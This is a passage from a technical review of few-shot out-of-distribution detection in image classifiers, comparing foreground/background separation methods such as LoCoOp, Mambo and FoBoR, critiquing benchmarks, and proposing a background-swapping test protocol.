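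The number of patches selected as background thus depends on the model's confidence, not on how much background the photograph contains. If the refined similarities roughly follow a normal distribution, the rule selects about 84% of the patches when $p_y$ is near 1 and 16% when it is near 0. If a close-up in which the cow fills the frame is very easy to classify, most of the cow would count as background. This doesn't seem to hurt average results. Applying the adjustment only to photographs with low confidence gave an FPR95 of 26.08%, compared with 25.31% for the full rule, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

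The ablation uses 16 shots and the four usual unfamiliar sets:

| Version of Mambo | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Background prompt only | 27.55 | 92.99 |
| With refined similarities | 27.06 | 93.22 |
| With an adjusted patch count | 27.44 | 93.17 |
| With both | 25.31 | 93.68 |

Each addition alone improves FPR95 by less than half a point, but together they improve it by 2.2 points. This may be because, as the paper also suggests, the adjusted threshold helps little while the similarities are noisy. Most of the combined gain comes from scenes, and FPR95 on iNaturalist worsens from 10.42% to 13.10%.

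The paper has no such test of the background prompt, its main idea, because every row includes it. The nearest comparison is SCT, which uses the same loss weights without a background prompt. Its FPR95 in the same paper is 27.78%, only 0.23 points worse than the first row. This comparison is imperfect because Mambo also has its own test score, R-MCM, the patch score with a background term described alongside DFB. The paper finds that R-MCM works better for Mambo than GL-MCM, so part of Mambo's lead over SCT may come from the score.

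It is also unclear how the background prompt learns. In the published loss, the prompt affects only which patches are above the threshold. A small change to the prompt usually changes neither that selection nor the loss, so ordinary gradient training would have no signal for improving it. In the paper's heat maps, however, the background prompt responds to grass and branches, so the code may include a step that the equations leave out. Comparing the trained prompt with a random, untrained one would show whether it has learned what background looks like.

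### FoBoR: weighting the background and correcting the foreground

*Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (January 2026) introduces FoBoR, which changes how training uses patches after another method has separated them into foreground and background. FoBoR can therefore extend LoCoOp, SCT or Mambo, and it adds no trainable parameters.

The first part addresses the fact that some backgrounds mislead more than others. Grass appears in many dog photographs and an aeroplane in very few, so suppressing grass should matter more for "dog". FoBoR multiplies the entropy of each background patch by

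$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\, p_y r_i}}$$

where $\eta = 5$ and $r_i$ measures the attention between the patch and the vector that summarises the image inside CLIP. The paper treats strong attention as a sign that the background is closely tied to the class.

These weights probably differ little in practice. The values of $r_i$ come from a softmax, which has to run over the patches for the weights to differ at all, so they add up to one. With 150 background patches, the average $r_i$ is 1/150, which gives a weight of 0.51 at $p_y = 0.9$. A patch with ten times the average attention would have a weight of 0.57. Unless a few patches receive nearly all the attention, the formula mostly halves the background loss. The direction of the attention is also odd. It measures how much the patch takes from the image summary, but the background's influence on the prediction would depend on how much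 the summary takes from the patch.

The second part deals with foreground patches that resemble another class, such as a husky's ears, which look like a wolf's. For each photograph, FoBoR finds the two classes most easily confused with the true one by combining the similarity between class names with the similarity between the image and each class. It then takes the three foreground patches that best match those classes and trains the model to favour neither the true class nor the confusable one for those patches. If a patch of brown hide is rated 90% cow and 10% horse when only those two classes are compared, the loss is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33. The loss is lowest, at −0.69, when each class is rated 50%. Minimising it therefore makes the hide neutral, so the model identifies the cow from its more distinctive parts.

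This could help with the deer, whose hide may also resemble a cow's. But it could also remove evidence that is useful for telling apart classes that differ mainly in their hides or markings.

The ablation adds each part to LoCoOp and gives FPR95 and then AUROC:

| Version | 1 shot | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 35.45 / 90.98 | 30.60 / 92.73 |
| With weighted background | 34.11 / 91.80 | 28.07 / 93.02 |
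| With corrected foreground | 34.83 / 91.08 | 30.07 / 92.88 |
| With both | 33.84 / 92.20 | 28.16 / 93.22 |

Weighting the background accounts for most of the improvement. With 16 shots, adding the foreground correction as well leaves FPR95 practically unchanged and raises AUROC by 0.2 points. But these test sets consist largely of scenes, textures and plants, so one would not expect a correction for look-alike animals to help on them.

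To test the weighting, the researchers replaced attention with three gradient-based measures, including Grad-CAM. FPR95 rose from 28.16% to between 32.36% and 41.75%, worse than LoCoOp without weights. This is good evidence that unsuitable weights do harm, but it doesn't establish that the attention weights find the most misleading background. A better control would give every patch a constant weight of 0.5. If that also reached an FPR95 of about 28%, the gain would come from a weaker background loss, not from treating patches differently.

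### Results under the same conditions

Results for the same method vary between papers. LoCoOp's average FPR95 with 16 shots is 28.66% in its own paper, 29.01% in Mambo's and 30.60% in FoBoR's. This spread is about as large as many of the claimed improvements, so the next table includes only runs by the FoBoR team. All use ViT-B/16, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar set. The usual sets are iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, and the near-OOD sets are SSB-Hard, NINCO and ImageNet-O. Each cell gives average FPR95, then AUROC. FA is a prompt-learning method that does not separate foreground from background.

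| Method | Usual sets, 1 shot | Usual sets, 16 shots | Near-OOD sets, 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 39.07 / 89.80 | 31.20 / 91.54 | – |
| LoCoOp | 35.45 / 90.98 | 30.60 / 92.73 | 57.50 / 81.00 |
| LoCoOp + FoBoR | 33.84 / 92.20 | 28.16 / 93.22 | 55.46 / 81.38 |
| SCT | 38.65 / 89.65 | 29.25 / 92.44 | 56.93 / 81.07 |
| SCT + FoBoR | 34.73 / 91.53 | 27.31 / 93.34 | 56.49 / 81.13 |
| Mambo | 35.11 / 90.80 | 27.12 / 93.12 | 55.94 / 81.64 |
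| Mambo + FoBoR | 31.48 / 92.20 | 26.02 / 93.55 | 54.78 / 81.97 |
| FA | 29.91 / 92.72 | 27.31 / 93.54 | – |
| FA + FoBoR | 28.79 / 93.02 | 26.11 / 93.81 | – |

FoBoR improves every average in the table, which is more convincing than any single gain. Several gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, Mambo's FPR95 with 16 shots falls by 1.1 points, but its standard deviation over three runs is 1.5.

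With one photograph per class, the methods that separate patches have little advantage over no training. Zero-shot GL-MCM had an FPR95 of 35.47% in the LoCoOp paper, almost the same as LoCoOp and Mambo here and better than SCT. FA does clearly better than all three with one shot and about as well as Mambo with 16. With 16 shots, FA has a lower FPR95 than Mambo on textures (30.79% against 42.16%) but a higher one on SUN (29.56% against 21.55%). Separating patches thus seems to help mainly with scenes, and other ways of training the prompt can do as well on average.

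*Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* also compares Mambo with Local-Prompt, which learns prompts for unfamiliar features directly. With 16 shots, Local-Prompt's FPR95 was 24.88%, slightly better than Mambo's 25.31%, although the paper's text describes Mambo's results as the best in every setting. Local-Prompt trains 9.83 million parameters, compared with Mambo's 41,000, and each pass through the data took about ten times as long, so Mambo is still attractive when computing power is limited.

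The near-OOD column is the closest to the deer example, and the detectors still accept more than half of those images. The Mambo paper reports far worse results on sets with the same names, with AUROCs of 49% to 52% for the methods it compares, which is chance level. The FoBoR paper, which shares several authors, reports 81% to 82%. Neither paper explains the difference, which is much too large to be random variation. Both rank Mambo above LoCoOp and SCT on these sets, but the conflicting figures leave it unclear how well any of these methods detects similar objects.

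### When the same similarities find the background and score the image

LoCoOp uses the class similarities to identify background patches during training and to measure how familiar an image is at test time. An error in the similarities can therefore affect both steps, and the second step does not correct errors made in the first.

Suppose CLIP already associates grass with cows, so that "cow" ranks 40th among the 1,000 classes for a patch of grass. With $K = 200$, the patch counts as foreground, and training does not weaken the association. At test time, the grass behind a deer raises the cow probability, and under GL-MCM that patch may supply the highest local value. The top-$K$ rule suppresses backgrounds that are weakly related to the true class but not those most typical of it, which cause spurious OOD errors. Lowering $K$ would treat more grass patches as background, but also more patches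 of the cow itself.

LoCoOp can also mistake foreground for background. If "cow" ranks 350th for a patch that shows only a hoof, LoCoOp trains the model not to match the hoof to any class. Photographs of partly hidden cows then look less familiar to the model, which loosens the 95% threshold. Birds on the wrong background had the same effect in Waterbirds.

Miyai and colleagues found that LoCoOp also improves on CoOp under the plain MCM score, which ignores patches at test time. With 16 shots, FPR95 falls from 36.83% to 33.98%. The benefit therefore does not depend on scoring patches with the same similarities that selected them, although selection and scoring still share the class vectors. In *GL-MCM*, they replaced CLIP's own patch vectors with SAN, a more accurate CLIP-based method for locating objects. FPR95 fell from 73.59% to 48.29% for the patch term alone, and from 35.25% to 32.91%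 for the combined score. Errors in locating the object therefore affect the score, but the whole-image term limits their effect.

The remedies differ in how far they avoid this circularity. Miyai and colleagues defend LoCoOp with pictures in which the selected patches look right. Yu and colleagues show pictures, from a model trained with CoOp, in which the selected patches look wrong. Neither set shows how often errors occur. Miyai and colleagues also call the benefit of separating foreground from background "theoretically guaranteed", citing Ming, Yin and Li. That theory concerns a classifier that uses only the object's features, so the guarantee does not cover a method that may misidentify those features.

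Yu and colleagues give uncertain photographs less weight, which helps with errors the model is unsure about but not with confident ones. Their method also does worse than LoCoOp in the one-shot results of both the Mambo and FoBoR papers. Mambo goes further by giving the background its own text vector. But that vector comes from the same CLIP model, the refinement uses the class similarity again, and the number of patches depends on the class probability. The Mambo paper reports that the background prompt often makes mistakes when an object resembles its surroundings or has few distinctive features. FoBoR keeps the original selection, and its attention weights also come from CLIP. If the grass counts as foreground, the background weights never apply to it, and the foreground correction applies only if it is among the three patches that best match the confusable classes.

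Lower average error on scenes and textures alone does not show that any of these changes made the selection more accurate, since a weaker background loss or a different test score could also lower the error. A direct check would use photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and measure what share of the selected patches lie outside the outlines and what share of the background the method finds. Researchers could then train LoCoOp twice, once with its own patches and once with the patches outside the outlines, and score both versions with MCM and with GL-MCM. If the version trained with the outlines is much better under both scores, selection errors are weakening the prompt. If the two versions are about equal but GL-MCM still accepts deer because of a patch of grass, the problem is in the score, and selecting training patches more accurately will not solve it.

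## How to test whether the detector responds to the object

Several of the methods described so far improved most on photographs of scenes and textures, where a detector can do well without recognising any object. A test can show whether a detector responds to the object or the background only if it varies the two separately, which the standard test sets rarely do.

### What differs in the usual test sets

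| Unfamiliar set | Usual familiar set | Content | Main difference from the familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR | House numbers | Object, surroundings and colours all at once |
| Textures | CIFAR, ImageNet | 47 kinds of surface pattern | Pattern; there may be no main object |
| Places | CIFAR, ImageNet | Scenes | Surroundings |
| SUN | ImageNet | Scenes | Surroundings |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of objects | Object |
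| SSB-Hard | ImageNet | 49,000 photographs in 980 categories | Object |
| NINCO | ImageNet | 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, mostly species and food | Object, and to some extent the source of the photographs |

A detector can do well on the first four sets while ignoring the object. For example, DFB detected nearly every texture image using only its background score. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, also criticise SUN, Textures and the plant photographs from iNaturalist because each covers a narrow domain.

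The last three sets test object recognition better. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images, and SSB-Hard comes from ImageNet-21K, which also contains the 1,000 familiar classes, so the new images hardly differ from the familiar ones in photographic style. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) took the images for NINCO from several sources but inspected each one to make sure it showed no familiar class. However, none of the three sets controls the background. New animals appear in their own habitats, so a detector for cows, sheep and horses could flag a dolphin because of the water.

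### The OpenOOD protocol

Zhang and colleagues designed OpenOOD v1.5 partly because papers used inconsistent test sets, and some earlier ones had tuned their detectors on the test images. For CIFAR-10, the benchmark keeps the images used for tuning separate from those used for testing. The classifier trains on the usual 50,000 images. Of the 10,000 familiar test images, 1,000 are set aside as validation images for choosing the detector's settings, and the other 9,000 are used for the test. The validation set's unfamiliar images come from 20 Tiny-ImageNet categories that do not appear in the test.

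Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 Tiny-ImageNet images and 1,305 Places images whose content overlapped with CIFAR. If a method trains on outside images, their classes must differ from those of the out-of-distribution test images. The first version of OpenOOD lacked this rule, so some detectors were trained on the same classes they were supposed to detect as out-of-distribution. The benchmark averages three training runs, except on the full ImageNet, where a run takes too much compute to repeat for every method. It reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately.

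No method is best on every benchmark under these rules. ASH, which sets small feature values to zero before computing the score, had the best AUROC on ImageNet among methods that leave the trained classifier unchanged, with 78.17% on near-OOD and 95.74% on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.27% and 78.49% respectively, well below the plain softmax score's 88.03% and 90.73%.

The protocol makes comparisons much fairer, but its averages still mix unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds with unfamiliar objects on new ones.

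### How an average can hide the failure

Suppose a test has 100 images for each combination of object and background, and a detector that reads only the background flags this many:

| | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| **Known object** | 5 | 90 |
| **Unknown object** | 8 | 92 |

The usual test compares known objects on their usual backgrounds with unknown objects on other backgrounds. The detector accepts 95% of the first group and only 8% of the second, an FPR95 of 8%, which looks excellent. But the test leaves out unknown objects on familiar backgrounds, such as deer in meadows, and the detector accepts 92% of the deer.

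Adding a few images of deer in meadows to the test doesn't expose the problem. If the detector misses 92% of these and 8% of the other unfamiliar images, and the deer make up a tenth of the unfamiliar images, the overall FPR95 is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 92 = 16.4%, which still looks good. With equal numbers of both kinds it is 50%, but a mediocre detector that misses half of each kind would get the same figure.

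When an unknown object replaces a known one, the detector flags 3 more images on usual backgrounds and 2 more on unusual ones. When an unusual background replaces a usual one, it flags 85 more images with known objects and 84 more with unknown ones. Each of the four groups has 100 images, so a difference of 2 or 3 could easily be chance, and these results are not evidence that the detector uses the object.

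How bad this is depends partly on whether the user wants the detector to flag the cow on the beach. If so, 285 of the 400 verdicts (71%) are right, but if the detector should accept it, only 205 (51%) are.

### Known classes among the unfamiliar images

Some test sets also have wrong labels. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) write in *ClusterMine* that almost 60% of the Places benchmark overlaps with ImageNet, and that researchers still widely use the collection containing Places to test ImageNet detectors. The estimate comes from the NINCO paper by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, who examined 400 random images from 50 Places categories that earlier researchers had chosen because ImageNet supposedly lacked them. Leaving aside unclear cases, 59.5% of the images showed something from an ImageNet class.

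The figure therefore describes only that selection from Places, and it is a share of images, not categories. With about 400 images, sampling error alone could put it off by five points in either direction. It also doesn't apply to tests on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes to overlap with.

Some categories themselves overlap with ImageNet classes, such as "hayfield", since "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images happen to contain a known object, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. A perfect detector should accept these overlapping images. If they were as easy to recognise as ordinary familiar images, it would accept 95% of them at the usual threshold, so its FPR95 on this selection would be about 57%.

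LoCoOp had an FPR95 of 32.87% on Places. If it used the same selection, as is common, it rejected about 45% of the photographs that contain known objects, even if every photograph it accepted contained one. An improvement on Places may therefore come partly from rejecting known objects in wide scenes, which is a plausible side effect of suppressing backgrounds.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show how images with a known object in the background can penalise a better network. In a photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background, a known class, with enough confidence to accept the picture. The test counted this as an error. A weaker network mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey with low confidence and flagged the picture, which the test counted as correct. A method that isolates the main object would also flag the flying fox, so its score would depend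 on how the test treats known objects in the background. NINCO avoids this problem by excluding every image that contains a known object, even in the background.

The same inspection found known classes in 41.6% of SSB-Hard, 25.6% of Textures and 20.2% of ImageNet-O, but in only 4.9% of OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs, and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. SSB-Hard and ImageNet-O were two of the three near-OOD sets in the FoBoR comparison, so some of the images that those detectors were marked wrong for accepting probably did show known objects. Cleaning a set can also change the gap between two detectors' results. On Places, it reduced FPR95 by 19.6% for the softmax score and by 26.3% for Mahalanobis distance.

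Adaloglou and colleagues tested on six sets with less overlap, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in about a fifth of the images in two of them, ImageNet-O and a reduced version of Textures.

### Classes that the network saw before

Pretraining causes a different problem, which is why CASOD does not use networks trained on ImageNet-21K. A network that has already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes might do worse on an animal that is really new to it.

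Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining helped more with the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K than with the others, and found no substantial difference. Galápagos fur seals show how little earlier exposure can help. A vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K identified 92% of those in NINCO as fur seals. But the study's best detector, which used a pretrained vision transformer and Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of them as familiar, often because it confused them with sea lions.

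This is reassuring for ImageNet-21K but leaves the question open for CLIP, whose training captions could have included the name of almost anything. Pretraining also gave the largest improvements to scores that use features, and the kind of pretraining mattered. CLIP without further training was not competitive with ordinary ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, although it had done well elsewhere. A separation method that uses a pretrained network therefore needs to be compared with a method that uses the same network.

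### Tests that separate new objects from new appearances

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to test semantic shift with as little covariate shift as possible. It contains 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K. They left out classes that overlap with a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes that a person could tell apart from the known ones, and six more hours removing mislabelled images.

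ImageNet-OOD also leaves out all living things, because the category tree behind ImageNet sorts them inconsistently. For example, the "herbivore" class contains pictures of cattle, but the tree doesn't connect it to the "cattle" class. ImageNet-OOD is therefore a good test for new kinds of object in general, but it cannot show whether a detector distinguishes a deer from a cow.

The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the familiar images come from ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, sketches, tattoos and other renditions of known classes.

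| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |

On OpenImage-O, ViM and ASH beat the softmax score by 4.3 and 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM matches the softmax score and ASH is slightly worse. The largest gain from any of the eight newer scores tested there was 0.9 points. In the last column, every result is below 50%, so a drawing of a known object tends to be rated as more unfamiliar than a photograph of an unknown one. This happens least often with the softmax score.

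The two unfamiliar sets contain different classes, so covariate shift may not explain all of the lost gains, but a more controlled experiment supports that explanation. Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, then compared groups of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD images at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct detected the known objects in new styles (ImageNet-R) better than the new objects (ImageNet-OOD).

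They also applied the scores to networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about any class, so the AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but blurred photographs consistently scored as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. This gives an easy check on a test set. If an untrained network can separate the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones, the two groups differ in something simpler than the objects they show.

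Full-spectrum tests take the opposite approach and include known objects with a changed appearance as familiar images. In the paper that introduced these tests, Yang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and counted the house numbers of SVHN as familiar, since they are digits too. In the ordinary test, which leaves out such images, a score that used only low-level style statistics had an AUROC of 99.96% on far-OOD images, even though it could not recognise digits.

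Adding the house numbers and another set of digits reversed the order of the detectors. On far-OOD images, the softmax score fell from 98.77% to 54.93%, while the paper's own method, which subtracts the style score, fell from 94.18% to 69.73%. The style score alone still reached 72.58%, which suggests that a detector could do well even on this version of the test by responding to style.

A similar reversal appeared in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test on ImageNet. On ordinary near-OOD images, the softmax score outperformed MOS, a method that groups the classes into broader categories, 76.02% to 72.85%. When the in-distribution set included corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes, MOS did better, 66.17% to 60.79%. Most of the other methods dropped by more than ten points.

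These benchmarks show that many detectors react strongly to changes in appearance, but they don't isolate the effect of the background, because blurring a picture or turning it into a sketch changes the cow as well as the background. Testing a separation method also requires images in which only the background changes.

### A protocol for testing the use of the object

Before running the test, the tester should write down the wanted verdict for each of the four combinations of object and background, because choosing the standard after seeing the results would make almost any detector look good. Standards differ. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider it important to detect covariate shift as well as semantic shift, which is the opposite of the full-spectrum rule. The tester also has to decide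 how to treat a photograph of a deer with a cow in the distance.

The threshold should come from familiar images alone, held back from both training and the final test. If the user wants beach cows accepted, these images should include some. When half the held-back images are cows on beaches, a threshold that accepts 95% of the total must accept at least 90% of the beach cows, so a detector that uses only the background will also accept about 90% of the deer on beaches. With 100 held-back images, the share of new familiar images that the threshold accepts typically misses the 95% target by about two points, and with 5,000 by about 0.3.

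Choosing other settings, such as the weight of a background term, may require out-of-distribution validation images. Keeping the classes of these images out of the test set, as OpenOOD does, is necessary but may not be enough, because if the validation images are all scenes, the chosen settings will suit scenes.

The next test swaps the background behind the object. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a way to make the pictures. A program outlines the object, a generator fills the hole left by removing it, and the program pastes the object onto a filled background from another photograph. The paper uses the results as training data, but the same steps can produce a test set that shows both cows and deer in meadows and on beaches.

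Every picture in such a test should be a composite. Even cows photographed in meadows should be pasted onto a different meadow, because otherwise the detector could respond to traces of pasting, a possible flaw in the Waterbirds test. The outlines should be drawn by hand, or at least by a different program than the detector uses, so that the test does not repeat the detector's mistakes. If cows often appear with fences or tractors, the test should also vary those separately. Zohrabi and colleagues do this with cars by placing another object beside each car and pasting both onto a city or country scene.

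The blanking test for masks also works on the detector. The AUROC for cows against deer should stay about as high as before when the backgrounds are blanked. It should fall to about 50% when the animals' whole bounding boxes are blanked, unless the size of a box reveals which animal it contained. If it remains high and box size doesn't explain it, the backgrounds separate the two groups.

*ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, includes a test in which uniform blue covers either the background or the object in pictures of almonds. A classifier's accuracy stayed about the same with the background covered, but fell to about 14% with the almonds covered. A second classifier, trained on the pictures with the almonds covered, also did poorly. Training the second classifier is useful because the first might have ignored a background cue that another network could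 use.

The choice of fill colour can distort an OOD score. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on plain black, white and grey images, which should be easy to flag. ViM on one pretrained vision transformer accepted none of the black images as in-distribution, but accepted 46% of the grey ones and all of the white ones. On a convolutional network without extra pretraining, ViM and Mahalanobis distance accepted every image of all three colours. It is therefore useful to try several fill colours here, as when checking masks, and to include a natural background.

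The report should give the number of images flagged in each of the four groups, then FPR95 and AUROC for each unfamiliar set. It should also compare known and unknown objects on the same background, where the background-only detector would score close to 50% AUROC. If a set has classes, the report should also give results for each class. The detector that accepted 98% of the fur seals had the best average FPR95 in its study, and it also accepted 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels.

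The tester should use several training runs, because the variation between them can be larger than the improvement. Across OpenOOD's three runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the far-OOD AUROC was 0.43 points for the softmax score and 15.51 points for OpenGAN, a method that trains a network to recognise outliers. Where possible, both detectors should use the same trained network in each run, so that the tester can compare them run by run. Suppose the whole-image detector has FPR95 values of 30%, 40% and 50% in three runs, and the separation method has 26%, 37% and 45%. The ranges overlap heavily, but the separation method is better in every run, by 4, 3 and 5 points. Results can also vary with the random pairing of objects and swapped backgrounds, so the tester should repeat the pairing too.

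The last step is to compare the method with a strong whole-image detector that uses the same backbone (the network that produces the features) and the same pretraining. The best detector depends on the backbone. ASH and ReAct were the two best on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 but did much worse on vision transformers, so the tester should try several detectors and choose one using the validation images.

Both detectors should also be trained on the same images with the same alterations. In OpenOOD, training with AugMix, which randomly alters and blends copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.17% to 82.16% without separating foreground from background. If only the separation method were trained with such alterations, it could show a four-point gain unrelated to finding the object. If the gain remains in a fair comparison on scenes but disappears for deer pasted into meadows,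 the method has become better at judging backgrounds.

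## When the image lacks the structure the method assumes

Some photographs do not divide into one object and its background. A picture may show a cow beside a deer, or a cow with a strip of ink across one corner. A method that separates foreground from background can fail on either, even if it works well on single animals in meadows. A different assumption about image structure may fix a particular failure, but mathematical results show that every detector needs some assumptions.

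### Why some assumption is unavoidable

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. Suppose cows, sheep and horses are equally common in the training set, and a detector gives every cow a score of 1, every sheep 2, every horse 3 and every deer 4. Against deer, its AUROC is 100%. Photographs from a dairy farm that has only cows also come from a different distribution, because only a third of the training images show cows. Each dairy photograph ties with the training cows and scores below the sheep and horses, so if a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.5/3, or 17%. If the scores are changed, the same problem arises with whichever animal now scores lowest. A detector that gives every image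 the same score gets 50%, the same as chance, against every distribution.

Most people would object to calling a herd of dairy cows unfamiliar. Their objection is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about which distributions matter.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) use PAC learning theory, which asks whether enough training examples will very probably bring a learner close to the best possible result. They find that detection is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar images may overlap, and that under some conditions it is not learnable even if they don't.

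To illustrate the second result, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of farm photograph, 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar, and nothing about a kind reveals which group it belongs to. Twenty training photographs cover at most 20 of the familiar kinds, or 4%. The detector can recognise those but has to guess about the rest, so its AUROC is about 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 50 = 52%. Thousands of photographs would be enough for this case, but not for one with a million kinds.

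The example is harsher than real life because real cows resemble each other, and a detector that relies on this resemblance can do much better than 52%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of training examples must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the second definition. In the farm example, too, a large enough set of photographs exists for any given number of kinds, but no single size works for all of them.

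### Three views of the background

Separation methods add a more specific assumption, that an image's parts play different roles. They disagree about the role of the background.

| View of the background | Example | What must be true | Image that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise to cancel | Likelihood ratio | Nothing outside the object should affect the verdict | Cow with an unknown machine behind it |
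| Evidence of unfamiliarity | DFB | Familiar images contain less background than unfamiliar ones | Small cow in a wide meadow |
| Sample of the unfamiliar | KIRBY | Unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones without their objects | Close-up of a deer |

The likelihood ratio also needs object and background to be independent, or at least a background that both of its models predict equally well.

Methods differ widely in how they treat a picture of an empty meadow. If a method cancels the background perfectly, nothing remains to score, so its result depends on whatever failed to cancel. DFB's background term rises to its maximum, and KIRBY should reject the picture because it trained on similar ones. Combining methods that treat the background differently can therefore backfire. For example, if a program blanked out the background before DFB scored the image, DFB's background output would receive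 a flat fill colour that it never saw in training.

All three views presuppose that the image has a foreground in the first place, and that a program can find it.

### More than one object

If a cow and a deer stand in the same meadow, there is no single right answer to whether the image is familiar. A mask that covers both animals gives the network a mixture of cow and deer features. A salient-object detector may outline only the larger animal. If that is the cow, the deer becomes part of the background, and a method that discards the background cannot flag it.

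An image that contains several known objects can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Li and colleagues studied ImageNet photographs that people had given more than one label. Classifiers were more uncertain about these than about other familiar images, and logit-based scores separated them from the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. A photograph of a cow beside a horse could therefore be flagged as unfamiliar even though both are known classes.

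One can check for this problem by cropping the image to each object and scoring the crops. If the scores differ widely, a single score for the whole image hides those differences. The remedy is object-level detection, which judges each object separately. An ordinary object detector first draws boxes and assigns each one a known class, and a second step decides whether the object in the box really belongs to a known class.

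*RUNA* (2025) does this with CLIP, using one image encoder for the whole picture and another for the region, and fine-tunes on a few examples to tell similar objects apart. *UNI-OOD*, published at CVPR 2026, reports better results than *RUNA* and also handles whole images, without needing the user to specify which of the two tasks to perform. It extracts features of the object and its surroundings separately and models how they interact. Here the surroundings include other objects, so the deer's surroundings include the cow. The method aims to separate useful context from spurious correlations. A deer standing among cows would be a hard test of that, because its context is as typical of a cow as possible.

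Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026), in *SAM3-O2D2*, avoid comparing features. They use SAM3, a successor to the Segment Anything Model that takes a word as its prompt and finds the matching objects. If the object detector reports a cow, the program asks SAM3 to find cows in the same picture. If SAM3 finds one in about the same place, the object counts as familiar. With the sign arranged so that higher means more unfamiliar, the score of a box $b$ is

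$$S(b) = 1 - \max\{\,u_m : \mathrm{IoU}(b, b_m) \ge 0.2\,\}$$

where $b_m$ are the boxes SAM3 returns for that class name and $u_m$ are its confidences. If no box overlaps enough, the score is 1. In one of their pictures, the object detector calls an elephant a cow. SAM3 finds no cow there, so the program flags the elephant.

The table compares its FPR95, in per cent, with that of RONIN, the best earlier method that needs no extra training. RONIN uses an image generator to repaint the object as the predicted class, then measures how closely the result resembles the original. Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs, and BDD100K contains driving scenes.

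| Familiar / unfamiliar | SAM3-O2D2 | RONIN |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC / COCO | 6.56 | 25.36 |
| Pascal VOC / OpenImages | 16.52 | 18.91 |
| BDD100K / COCO | 4.55 | 26.03 |
| BDD100K / OpenImages | 5.00 | 23.33 |

It is also faster, taking 0.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.48 for the fastest version of RONIN. Small objects are still harder than large ones, with an FPR95 of 21.74% compared with 3.72% on the first pair of datasets. But RONIN's AUROC on small objects was only 51%, about chance.

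In the standard benchmarks for this task, known and unknown objects never appear in the same picture, which makes a loose overlap rule look safer than it is. Suppose a deer, which is unknown, stands beside a cow, which is known. Their boxes are both 10 units wide and 10 high, and overlap in a strip 4 units wide. They share 40 square units out of 160, an IoU of 0.25. If the object detector calls the deer a cow, the overlap with SAM3's box around the real cow can make the wrong label pass the check. Görnhardt and colleagues got their best results with a threshold of 0.1 but recommend 0.2 because of this risk, though even 0.2 may be too low in a crowded herd.

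The method also evaluates only the objects that the object detector reports. Depending on the datasets, the detector reported no known object in 37% to 76% of the unfamiliar pictures. If it overlooks a deer, the method doesn't evaluate the deer, and the miss doesn't count as an error in FPR95. A user who needs to know about every unfamiliar object therefore has to measure how many the detector misses.

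### Masks that go wrong on unknown objects

Dividing the image into objects makes the result depend even more on locating them correctly. Segmenters are trained on known categories, and salient-object detectors are trained mostly on pictures with an obvious subject, so a model that produces good masks for cows may produce poor ones for deer. If the mask covers only the deer's brown flank, a method that scores the foreground may fail to detect that the deer is out-of-distribution.

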